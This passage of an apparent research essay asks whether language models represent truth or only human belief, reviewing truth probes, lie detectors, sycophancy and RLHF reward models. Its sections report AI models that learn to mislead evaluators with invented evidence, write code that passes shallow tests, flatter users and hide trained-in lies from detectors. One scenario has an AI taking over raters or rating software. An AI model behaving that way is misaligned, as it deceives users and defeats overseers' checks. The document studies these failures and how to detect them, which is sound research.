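Marks and Tegmark tested three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2 on simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. In the two bigger models, a plot of the activations showed true and false statements forming separate groups. The direction between the groups sometimes differed from one kind of statement to another, but less so in larger models. Probes also generalized better when their training set included opposite statements. Those trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller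 than another were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words, which have little in common with the number statements except that they can be true or false.

Marks and Tegmark checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, so the more probable negated statements tended to be false. On some sets of these statements, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance, while truth probes were much more accurate.

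They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it a Spanish word with a wrong translation and asked whether the statement was true, then shifted the activations along the probe's direction as the model processed the prompt. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement exactly like a true one. In the middle-sized model, a direction found by subtracting averages scored 0.85. A direction found by logistic regression on the same statements about cities scored only 0.33, though the two probes were about equally accurate. The direction for likely text, also found by subtracting averages, scored 0.70 despite being a poor guide to truth, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

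This is good evidence that LLaMA-2 represents more than the plausibility of a sentence. Marks and Tegmark say it does not show whether the model represents truth or what is uncontroversial, widely believed, or believed by educated people, because these coincide in the statements they chose. Some of their harder test statements came from a collection of claims that people had judged true or false, and they kept only those on which the judges did not disagree. Any misconception the judges shared could therefore have ended up in the labels. The collection labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, but that depends on whether a botanist or a cook is speaking.

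Marks and Tegmark included negations so that close association would stop predicting the labels. Researchers could include well-documented misconceptions in the same way, so that common belief would stop predicting the labels too. If the resulting probe correctly classified misconceptions about other subjects, the model's activations would contain a general distinction between what is true and what most people think.

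### When the model's beliefs differ from its words

More recent work has focused on lies. To study them, researchers need models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. He compared four lie detectors: two probes on the activations, one detector that used the probabilities the model gave to words, and a judge that read the written reasoning.

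Across 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector got much worse. Only the judge still did well, averaging 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers. The judge had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

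The drop suggests that a probe can learn something that accompanies lying on instruction but is missing when a model has learned to lie through training. Mallen and colleagues' probes still worked when the context changed from truthful to untruthful, but Cooney's largely stopped working when the lying came from training instead of instruction. Anyone who relies on a truth probe would have to consider both kinds of change.

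A model can also have hidden knowledge that no training example states. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give hints about a secret word by showing them example hints but never the word itself, which each model had to infer. The researchers then turned the activations of a late layer into guesses about the next word and averaged them over the model's response. With five guesses for each of ten responses, the secret word appeared among the guesses for 75% of the models. A second language model that only read the hints did better, finding the word for 95% of the models with one guess per response. Here, too, the experimenters chose the secret and knew what to look for.

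A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. If someone asks whether the diamond is safe and the model replies that the camera shows it on its stand, the reply may be true even though the diamond has been stolen. A probe that checks the truth of the reply would not flag it, so the owner would have to ask about the diamond itself.

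### Confusing what someone believes with what is so

A model that separates truth from belief internally might still confuse them in conversation. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examines how well language models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tests 24 models on 13,000 questions. In some of these, a user states a belief and the model must say whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

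All the models did badly at identifying users' false beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Both are older models, but the newest ones in the study were over 90% reliable at judging whether plain statements were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*. So the failure had little to do with not knowing the facts.

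These errors are the opposite of what Gao expects. The model represents what is true and lets it override what the user plainly believes, whereas a model that had learned only how people think should answer the question easily. But the model may still represent the user's belief perfectly well and tend to correct false claims whatever the question was, perhaps because of its training as an assistant.

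*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines this habit by replacing "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all, and by comparing instructions that require, permit or forbid the model to check the facts. As its title indicates, performance depends on the phrasing. A habit of answering explains this better than a missing concept does, since a model with no concept of belief would gain little from a change of verb.

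### Questions that people commonly get wrong

Farquhar and colleagues came closest to testing a truth probe on misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat popular errors. Their methods did poorly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, when the prompt gave only a question, an answer and the words "True or false?" The model's activations also showed no visible grouping into true and false. The methods did better, and the groups became somewhat clearer, when the prompt first told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences between the two prompts were less systematic in other models.

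Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods are unreliable, because a probe for truth should not need such instructions. There are at least two other possible explanations. Burns and colleagues had pointed out that CCS can work only if the model actively evaluates whether a text is true, and the instructions may have caused Chinchilla to do so. Or perhaps Chinchilla represents what the current speaker would accept as true, and the instructions replaced an ordinary speaker with a careful one. In that case, the plain prompt had produced something closer to h, and the instructions moved it towards the rule of a better-informed person. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A weak result from an unsupervised method also doesn't show that the information is absent, since a probe trained on corrected misconceptions might have found it under either prompt.

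Success on TruthfulQA would show only that a model distinguishes popular belief from expert belief, because experts supply the answers. To test whether a model distinguishes expert belief from truth, researchers would need questions that experts got wrong when the training data ended but that have since been answered correctly. They could, for example, train a model only on text from before 1750, when educated people thought water was an element, and probe whether it represents the claim that water is a compound as true. Failure would mean little, because the text may contain no evidence for that claim. But if probes of such models matched later discoveries more often than the experts of the time did, the result would be hard to explain by what the models had learned about people's beliefs.

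## What assistants trained on human ratings learn

Developers train an assistant such as ChatGPT in two stages. The model first learns to predict text that people wrote, then to write responses that people rate highly. It can pick up common misconceptions in the first stage and the raters' habits in the second.

### Falsehoods copied from text

For a while, larger language models were worse at some questions than smaller ones. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror. A larger one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

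The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

Gao's argument predicts this result. If people often write that a broken mirror brings bad luck, a model that predicts their writing better will be more likely to write it too. But there are other possible explanations. Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as a true answer, which favours small models that say little. They also removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right, which lowers that model's score.

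Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern. Larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between prewritten answers, and the trend appeared in models that had not been used to select the questions. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so they had learned more facts as well as more myths.

These results are now out of date. Most of the models had learned only to predict text, and Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning on truthful examples or human ratings to help. Models released soon afterwards, some of which had such training, did better but still fell well short of the human score. Joshi and colleagues later made Alpaca more truthful, which suggests that it already had some of the knowledge it needed. In the 2025 study by Suzgun and colleagues, the newest models usually judged plain statements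 correctly.

A high score on TruthfulQA would now be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been online since 2021. Developers have also mostly replaced the goal of continuing a text with that of pleasing human raters, who have their own misconceptions.

### How ratings become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. A reward model learns from many such choices to score responses, and engineers then train the assistant to write ones that score highly.

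As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain, the scores typically follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices. A reward model therefore predicts human judgements, and Gao's argument applies to it directly.

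Suppose raters compare a correct response with a wrong but flattering one. If they can all tell which is correct but press the wrong button 30% of the time, the correct response ends up about 0.85 points ahead. These random mistakes shrink its lead but don't reverse it. If the flattery instead persuades 60% of the raters to choose the wrong response, that response ends up about 0.41 points ahead. An assistant that always wrote the higher-scoring response would then flatter every user, even though 40% of the raters chose the correct response.

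The robot hand that Doomimir mentioned to Simplicia, which only appeared to grasp a ball, is an early case from 2017. People compared its attempts, a network learned to predict their choices, and the hand was trained to get high scores from the network. The ratings rewarded whatever looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, including a hand held between the camera and the ball. The hand found that position by trial and error, without needing a theory of human vision.

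Ratings can also depend on things outside the responses. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while one who doubts it may prefer the detour. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by changing what the raters believed about the system's abilities.

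Neither rater is necessarily wrong about roads. But standard methods assume that a rater judges only what she sees in the clip, so the reward model would treat one rater's distrust of the driver as a dislike of the road. As with Steinhardt's cold drinks, the model can predict the choice and still be wrong about the reason for it.

### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy is the habit of seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

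To test whether ratings encourage assistants to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a collection of ratings that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same ratings. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most useful features for predicting those choices. However, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

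Agreement is often the right response, however, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of ratings. A language model scored how far each response agreed with the user. They then took the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable response and subtracted the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one:

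| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers imagining they wrote the request) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users comparing responses to their own prompts) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries, chosen to study diverse values) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, people clearly favoured responses that sided with them on moral and personal matters where they were wrong, but in Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred responses that didn't. There may be no single human rule for a reward model to learn here. It will learn how a particular group of people rates responses on a particular task.

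Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so they could not observe what one would learn. They point out that raters who reward agreement for good reasons could still teach a model that agreement is good in general. A model that learned this would be sycophantic even though its raters were not. This could happen because, if most users in the data are right, a model that detects agreement will predict the ratings well, much as a model that detects grass will do well on photographs of trees.

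Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing raters' mistakes directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses endorsing them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these responses above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response scored higher almost half the time. The false responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts using another reward model.

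Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the false responses with the explained corrections. They too tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the false responses were not flattering them. Some found the false response more convincing. The reward model had a similar weakness on these questions.

The reward model chose less sycophantic responses when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. Much like Maia-2 at a low skill setting, it seems to have had information that it did not fully use in its ordinary scores.

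Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training had probably contributed. Some forms then increased during reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

### Wrong answers that convince more people

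If an assistant learns what persuades raters, people should approve more of its answers without the answers getting better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

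Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question-answering task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. People usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This rule agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

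| Reward used in training | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests of a program | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

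The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. In the first row, people choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time after the training. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both times. People judging programs spent slightly longer after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers with irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people tended to write. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8%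 of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The comparison shows that much of the change came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

It is less clear how much the reward models had learned from their raters' mistakes. The people who evaluated similar arguments for the first reward model had no time limit, so they should have been harder to mislead than evaluators with three minutes. Perhaps those arguments persuaded them too, or perhaps the reward model had learned a rough preference for confident, coherent prose, and the assistant exploited it in ways that also happened to work on people in a hurry. In the programming task, the researchers wrote the raters' habit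 into the reward themselves, so that experiment shows what happens when a model trains against a human shortcut, but not that a reward model would have learned the shortcut.

A probe did little better than chance at detecting the trained model's wrong programs, although the same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that experimenters had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe was built by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was helpful, so the model may still have represented which programs were correct.

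### Biases that no rater has

Some of the features that reward models favour are hard to attribute to people. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for such features in Skywork-V2-8B, which then topped a leading benchmark for reward models. A language model read responses and their scores and suggested features that might raise a score. Other models rewrote responses to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues counted a feature as a bias if adding it raised the average score but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses worse. They kept the most promising suggestions, generated variations on them, and repeated the process.

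Most surprisingly, the reward model often gave a higher score to responses with three spaces between words. The search found this by accident, after a typo in one response led to a suggestion about spelling mistakes, then repeated words, and finally extra spaces. In the batch that produced the final version, Claude preferred the triple-spaced response only about 3% of the time.

Another bias appeared when users asked about plausible but fictitious events. Adding invented details raised the score by about 2.5 points on average, but Claude preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that such preferences may help explain why RLHF made models more convincing in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

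These two biases probably have different origins. A rater who has never heard of an event can't easily tell that its details are invented, and she may well prefer a specific answer to a vague one. She probably wouldn't prefer triple spaces. The preference for invented details could therefore be a faithful copy of human judgement, but the preference for triple spaces looks like an artefact of the reward model, as if a model of the tree labeller had also accepted lampposts. Only a copy of human judgement would support Gao's claim that training teaches a model the human classification algorithm. Both preferences lead to bad responses, and someone who sees only the scores could not tell the two preferences apart.

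Wang and colleagues compared the reward model with Claude, not with human raters. They judged for themselves that people would find the biases undesirable. This is easy to believe of the triple spaces, but someone who knows that details are invented may rate a response differently from someone who has to rate it without checking. To find out whether raters share the preference for invented details, researchers would have to show them the same pairs under their normal working conditions.

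Comparing reward models with one another also reveals artefacts. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model scored "LOVE" highest, while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The first model's lowest-scoring tokens were mainly slurs and words for violence, but many of the second's were fragments of computer code. Models built on the same underlying language model resembled one another more than their benchmark rankings would predict, which suggests that some of their scoring patterns came from pretraining. One-word answers are unlike most of a reward model's training data, so they may exaggerate the differences between models.

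Several models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think these words may appear disproportionately in offensive responses that raters rejected. If so, the raters were right to reject the responses, and the reward model learned to penalise the words instead of the insults. We can't conclude from its scores that the raters disliked these groups.

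### What a sycophantic assistant doesn't tell us

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. It thought this had weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of users, and OpenAI's early view was that several changes might have combined to cause the problem.

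The explanation is plausible, especially given the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, where users also rated responses to their own messages. But although many people saw the result of the update, nobody outside OpenAI could compare it with the same update without the thumbs-up ratings. People can't tell from the flattery alone whether users rewarded it, the reward model overgeneralised from cases where users were right, or something else in the update caused it.

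Controlled experiments show that some of the other causes are real. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from another language model, without human ratings of its responses. The scoring instructions described values such as supportiveness, and some turned out to reward agreement. One set told the scoring model to favour responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, the researchers compared instructions that emphasised the value with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of cases when trained with the first kind of instructions and 36.9% when trained with the second. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values.

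An assistant can also become more sycophantic without any new training. In the same study, placing a one-paragraph description of the user just before a message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore agree with them inappropriately more often.

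To show that raters' mistakes caused an assistant's behaviour, engineers would need to train two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs of responses, one with the raters' choices and one with the choices of people who had time to check the facts. They could then train an assistant against each reward model. If only the first assistant learned to defend wrong answers, and its answers fooled new raters working under the same conditions as the original ones, the engineers could reasonably conclude that it had learned from the raters' mistakes. If both assistants learned the same behaviour, such as putting three spaces between words, the raters' mistakes would not explain it.

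## Whether a model can be pointed at the true concept

Training on ratings directs an assistant at whatever earns high ratings. If a model already understands what people value, engineers might do better to aim it at that understanding directly. Gao was once optimistic because he expected systems to learn human values from all the human data in language models, after which "we would just have to point to that".

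### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth turned this hope into a specific strategy, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". A *search* here is a process inside an AI that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it.

The strategy depends on two assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so the AI has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that the AI has a general-purpose search that would work equally well on a different goal. Engineers would then use very good interpretability tools, which show what the parts of a network represent, to find the concept and the search, and would rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

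Because the engineers would set the goal themselves, the goal training had given the AI would no longer matter. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't think the strategy is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that they would have to write the target in terms of the AI's own concepts, and probably rewrite it repeatedly during training.

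Some commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubt that capable AIs will contain such a search. One points out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It must use most of its computation to propose a few good ones, so a new rule for choosing among them may change little. Another imagines giving the chess program Stockfish a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. Its search would still run, but its shortcuts for judging who is winning would be useless.

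Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, knowing the straight-line distance helps whatever the destination. He thinks people have a retargetable search too, and cites one person's job, which included prototyping an office, housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first commenter came to accept that an AI could work this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on habits suited to their training.

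### Finding the concept and asking for it

Gao's main objection in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* would apply even to an AI with a perfectly retargetable search, because it concerns the target. The rule people actually use, h, is more useful for predicting them than the idealised concept, c, so engineers who look for "tree" inside the model are likely to find h. If they test the candidates on examples that people have labelled, h will match every label, while c will disagree with the labels whenever a fake fooled the labellers. Aiming the search at h has the same problem as training the AI on human scores for whether things look like trees.

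An engineer who has built a replica can reject any candidate rule that accepts it as genuine. This removes the versions of h that are most easily fooled, but it doesn't distinguish c from the rule used by a person who knows about that kind of replica. The SmartVault counterexamples show that this problem can remain even with the best-informed labeller.

The engineer could instead ask the model for things that are *actually* trees, whatever people think of them. Gao says that this "just passes the buck", because the same model has to interpret the words. People often write "actually" when they correct someone, as when a botanist says a palm is not actually a tree. A model could predict such sentences well by switching from a casual speaker's rule to a botanist's. If the engineer adds that she doesn't mean the botanist's opinion either, the model has to interpret that sentence too.

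Such instructions can still help. Prompts that ask for truthful answers have made several models more truthful, perhaps by getting them to apply the rule that better-informed people use. Gao accepts that a powerful enough network might one day work out the true translation on request, but he thinks we would probably be long dead by then.

### Fakes under search

A rule that mistakes good replicas for trees does little harm in a forest survey. Nobody selected the objects to fool the rule, so it misjudges only the few replicas. But a search picks whatever the rule scores highest, so it selects for objects that fool the rule.

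Suppose that one plan in 10,000 produces a convincing fake, and that a fake scores higher than any honest plan. An AI draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score:

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan produces a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The scoring rule is the same in every row, and it is wrong about only one plan in 10,000.

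The calculation assumes that the fakes get the top scores, which need not be true. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, who helped prove theorems about this, considers a score that is the sum of a plan's real value and an independent error. If very large values are much more common than very large errors, a very high score usually means that the plan is very good, and stricter selection keeps finding better plans. Another reader doubts that the error is independent of the value in the cases that matter, because a badly specified score may have almost nothing to do with real value outside the situations it was fitted to.

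Whether search finds fakes therefore depends on how hard they are to make compared with the real thing. An oak takes decades to grow, while someone could make a papier-mâché replica in a few days.

### Tyre's trillion examples

Eli Tyre, who questions Wentworth in the dialogue, hopes that a trillion examples of happy situations would constrain the concept in every way that matters. If so, the AI could optimise very hard and still produce something recognisably good, if strange.

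Wentworth grants that things might turn out all right if engineers managed to aim an AI at the true concept, but he doubts that training on ratings would do this. He expects the AI to end up pursuing its concept of the rating process instead.

Its next actions would depend on how it represents that process. If it represents the process as a person judging snapshots of certain places, it might make those places look perfect on camera and use the rest of the universe to do so. If it represents the process as the actual raters, it might lock them into suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button. Or it might take over the rating software and fill the database with approvals.

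Tyre objects that training would penalise such behaviour, because raters who saw the AI lock up simulated people would give it a terrible score. Wentworth answers that an AI with a detailed model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation. It would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters would disapprove, and after training the same reasoning would lead it to lock up real people. It would not have to plan any deception in advance.

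Tyre remains unsure, because ordinary training also rewards much behaviour that really is good, and some of that may become part of what the AI wants. The AI might learn not to hurt people before it understands the ratings, then protect that value from later training. He admits that he has talked himself into a bizarre scenario.

More examples help only if some of them fit one candidate concept but not another. Wentworth notes that even all-knowing raters would not settle whether the AI's goal is happiness or high ratings, because the two would agree throughout training. A trillion labeled scenes could teach a classifier to recognize happiness correctly without determining whether a planner aims at the happiness in the scenes or at their labels.

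Tyre also gives an encouraging example from evolution. People learn what counts as high status in their own culture, and many plan whole careers around it. Natural selection somehow connected this learned concept to human planning, and the connection has held in societies nothing like those in which humans evolved. Status is an unusually easy target, though, because it consists largely of other people's opinions. Someone whom everyone considers important mostly is important, so a search for high-status people would find few who only appear to have status.

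### Measured outcomes and automatic checks

Engineers can train a model on something they can measure instead of on human opinions. In mathematics, for example, they can reward a model when its answer matches a known solution. In the earlier experiments with persuasive arguments and programs, rewarding correct answers made models more accurate and less misleading. Similarly, in the knee X-ray study, a network trained on patients' reports of pain learned things that radiologists' grades left out.

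Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that such checks don't exist for most tasks. They also cite evidence that models learn to exploit reward signals that people design. A check is another rule, and a search can find ways to satisfy it without producing the real thing. If inspectors start drilling into trees, an AI can pass inspection by putting a wooden core inside the papier-mâché. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Formal proofs are close to the ideal case, because a computer can verify every step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

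A good check also covers only what developers can observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Developers can reward truthful answers about things they can observe, but they can't directly observe the beliefs of an AI they don't know how to interpret. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable agent with enough knowledge of its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. The reverse does not follow, because a human simulator can answer every checkable question truthfully without reporting what the predictor knows about things developers can't check.

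### Labels without people

Another approach has the model label the examples itself. Wen and colleagues call their method *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), the method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the others, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled correct. α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Without I(D), the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

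The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

The results for Llama 3.1 models were surprisingly good:

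| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label per example) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

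The TruthfulQA result bears most directly on Gao's argument. If labelling by popular belief gave the most coherent set of labels, ICM should have labelled many misconceptions as true. It mostly agreed with the answer key, although nobody had told the model which answers were right. CCS, the earlier method without labels, reached only 63%. However, the questions had been online for years, and Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data to see whether it contained them. The key also records what experts believe, so the model may have matched expert opinion rather than the truth.

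The blog posts avoid the second problem because the labels come from what the bloggers reported about themselves. Five people who tried the task were right about 60% of the time. Their labels were perfectly consistent with one another, but ICM found a more accurate rule, so it does not always learn the rule people would use.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But a different reward model scored the assistants, so any errors it shared with them would not have shown up.

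ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and the prominent concept may be the wrong one. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods for this danger. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy by repeatedly feeding a model's own labels back to it as examples. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Given politicians' comments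 and other public statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true. The stand-in for ICM made this mistake too, though it did better than the others on a similar test with rude comments.

The methods were also nearly as confident about political value judgements as about sums. This is a bad sign for words like "happiness", which may not refer to a single thing. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because engineers need these methods most when they have no correct labels to compare the results against.

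A theory of why coherence works implies the same weakness. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) show that looking for coherent answers is equivalent to looking for answers with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. The method succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. But pretraining fits the model to what people write. Suppose it can predict each of 100 labels with a probability of 0.9 if they follow popular belief, but only 0.8 if they follow the truth. The popular labels then take about 15 bits to describe and the true ones about 32, so a search for coherence would choose the popular ones. The TruthfulQA result suggests this doesn't happen with well-known misconceptions, but a model has seen those corrected many times.

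### Treating writing as evidence

The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to change what models learn from text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that explains observations and estimates probabilities. Unlike a language model, it would model the world and not only human language.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could encourage this. Before training, a process called contextualisation rewrites each source. It turns direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations into plain statements of fact, and nearly everything else into a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, "this is an oak" becomes "a reporter wrote that this is an oak". The system, called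 the Predictor, must then treat "this is an oak" as one possible explanation for the reporter's statement and estimate its probability.

Suppose the object stands in a film studio, where 60% of the things that look like trees are replicas. The reporter calls 99% of real trees trees, and 90% of replicas. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one is real is

(0.4 × 0.99) / (0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 42%.

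The Predictor could assign a probability of 1 to the statement that the reporter wrote "oak" and still assign a probability above one half to the statement that the object is a replica. An engineer could query each statement separately because the two are worded differently.

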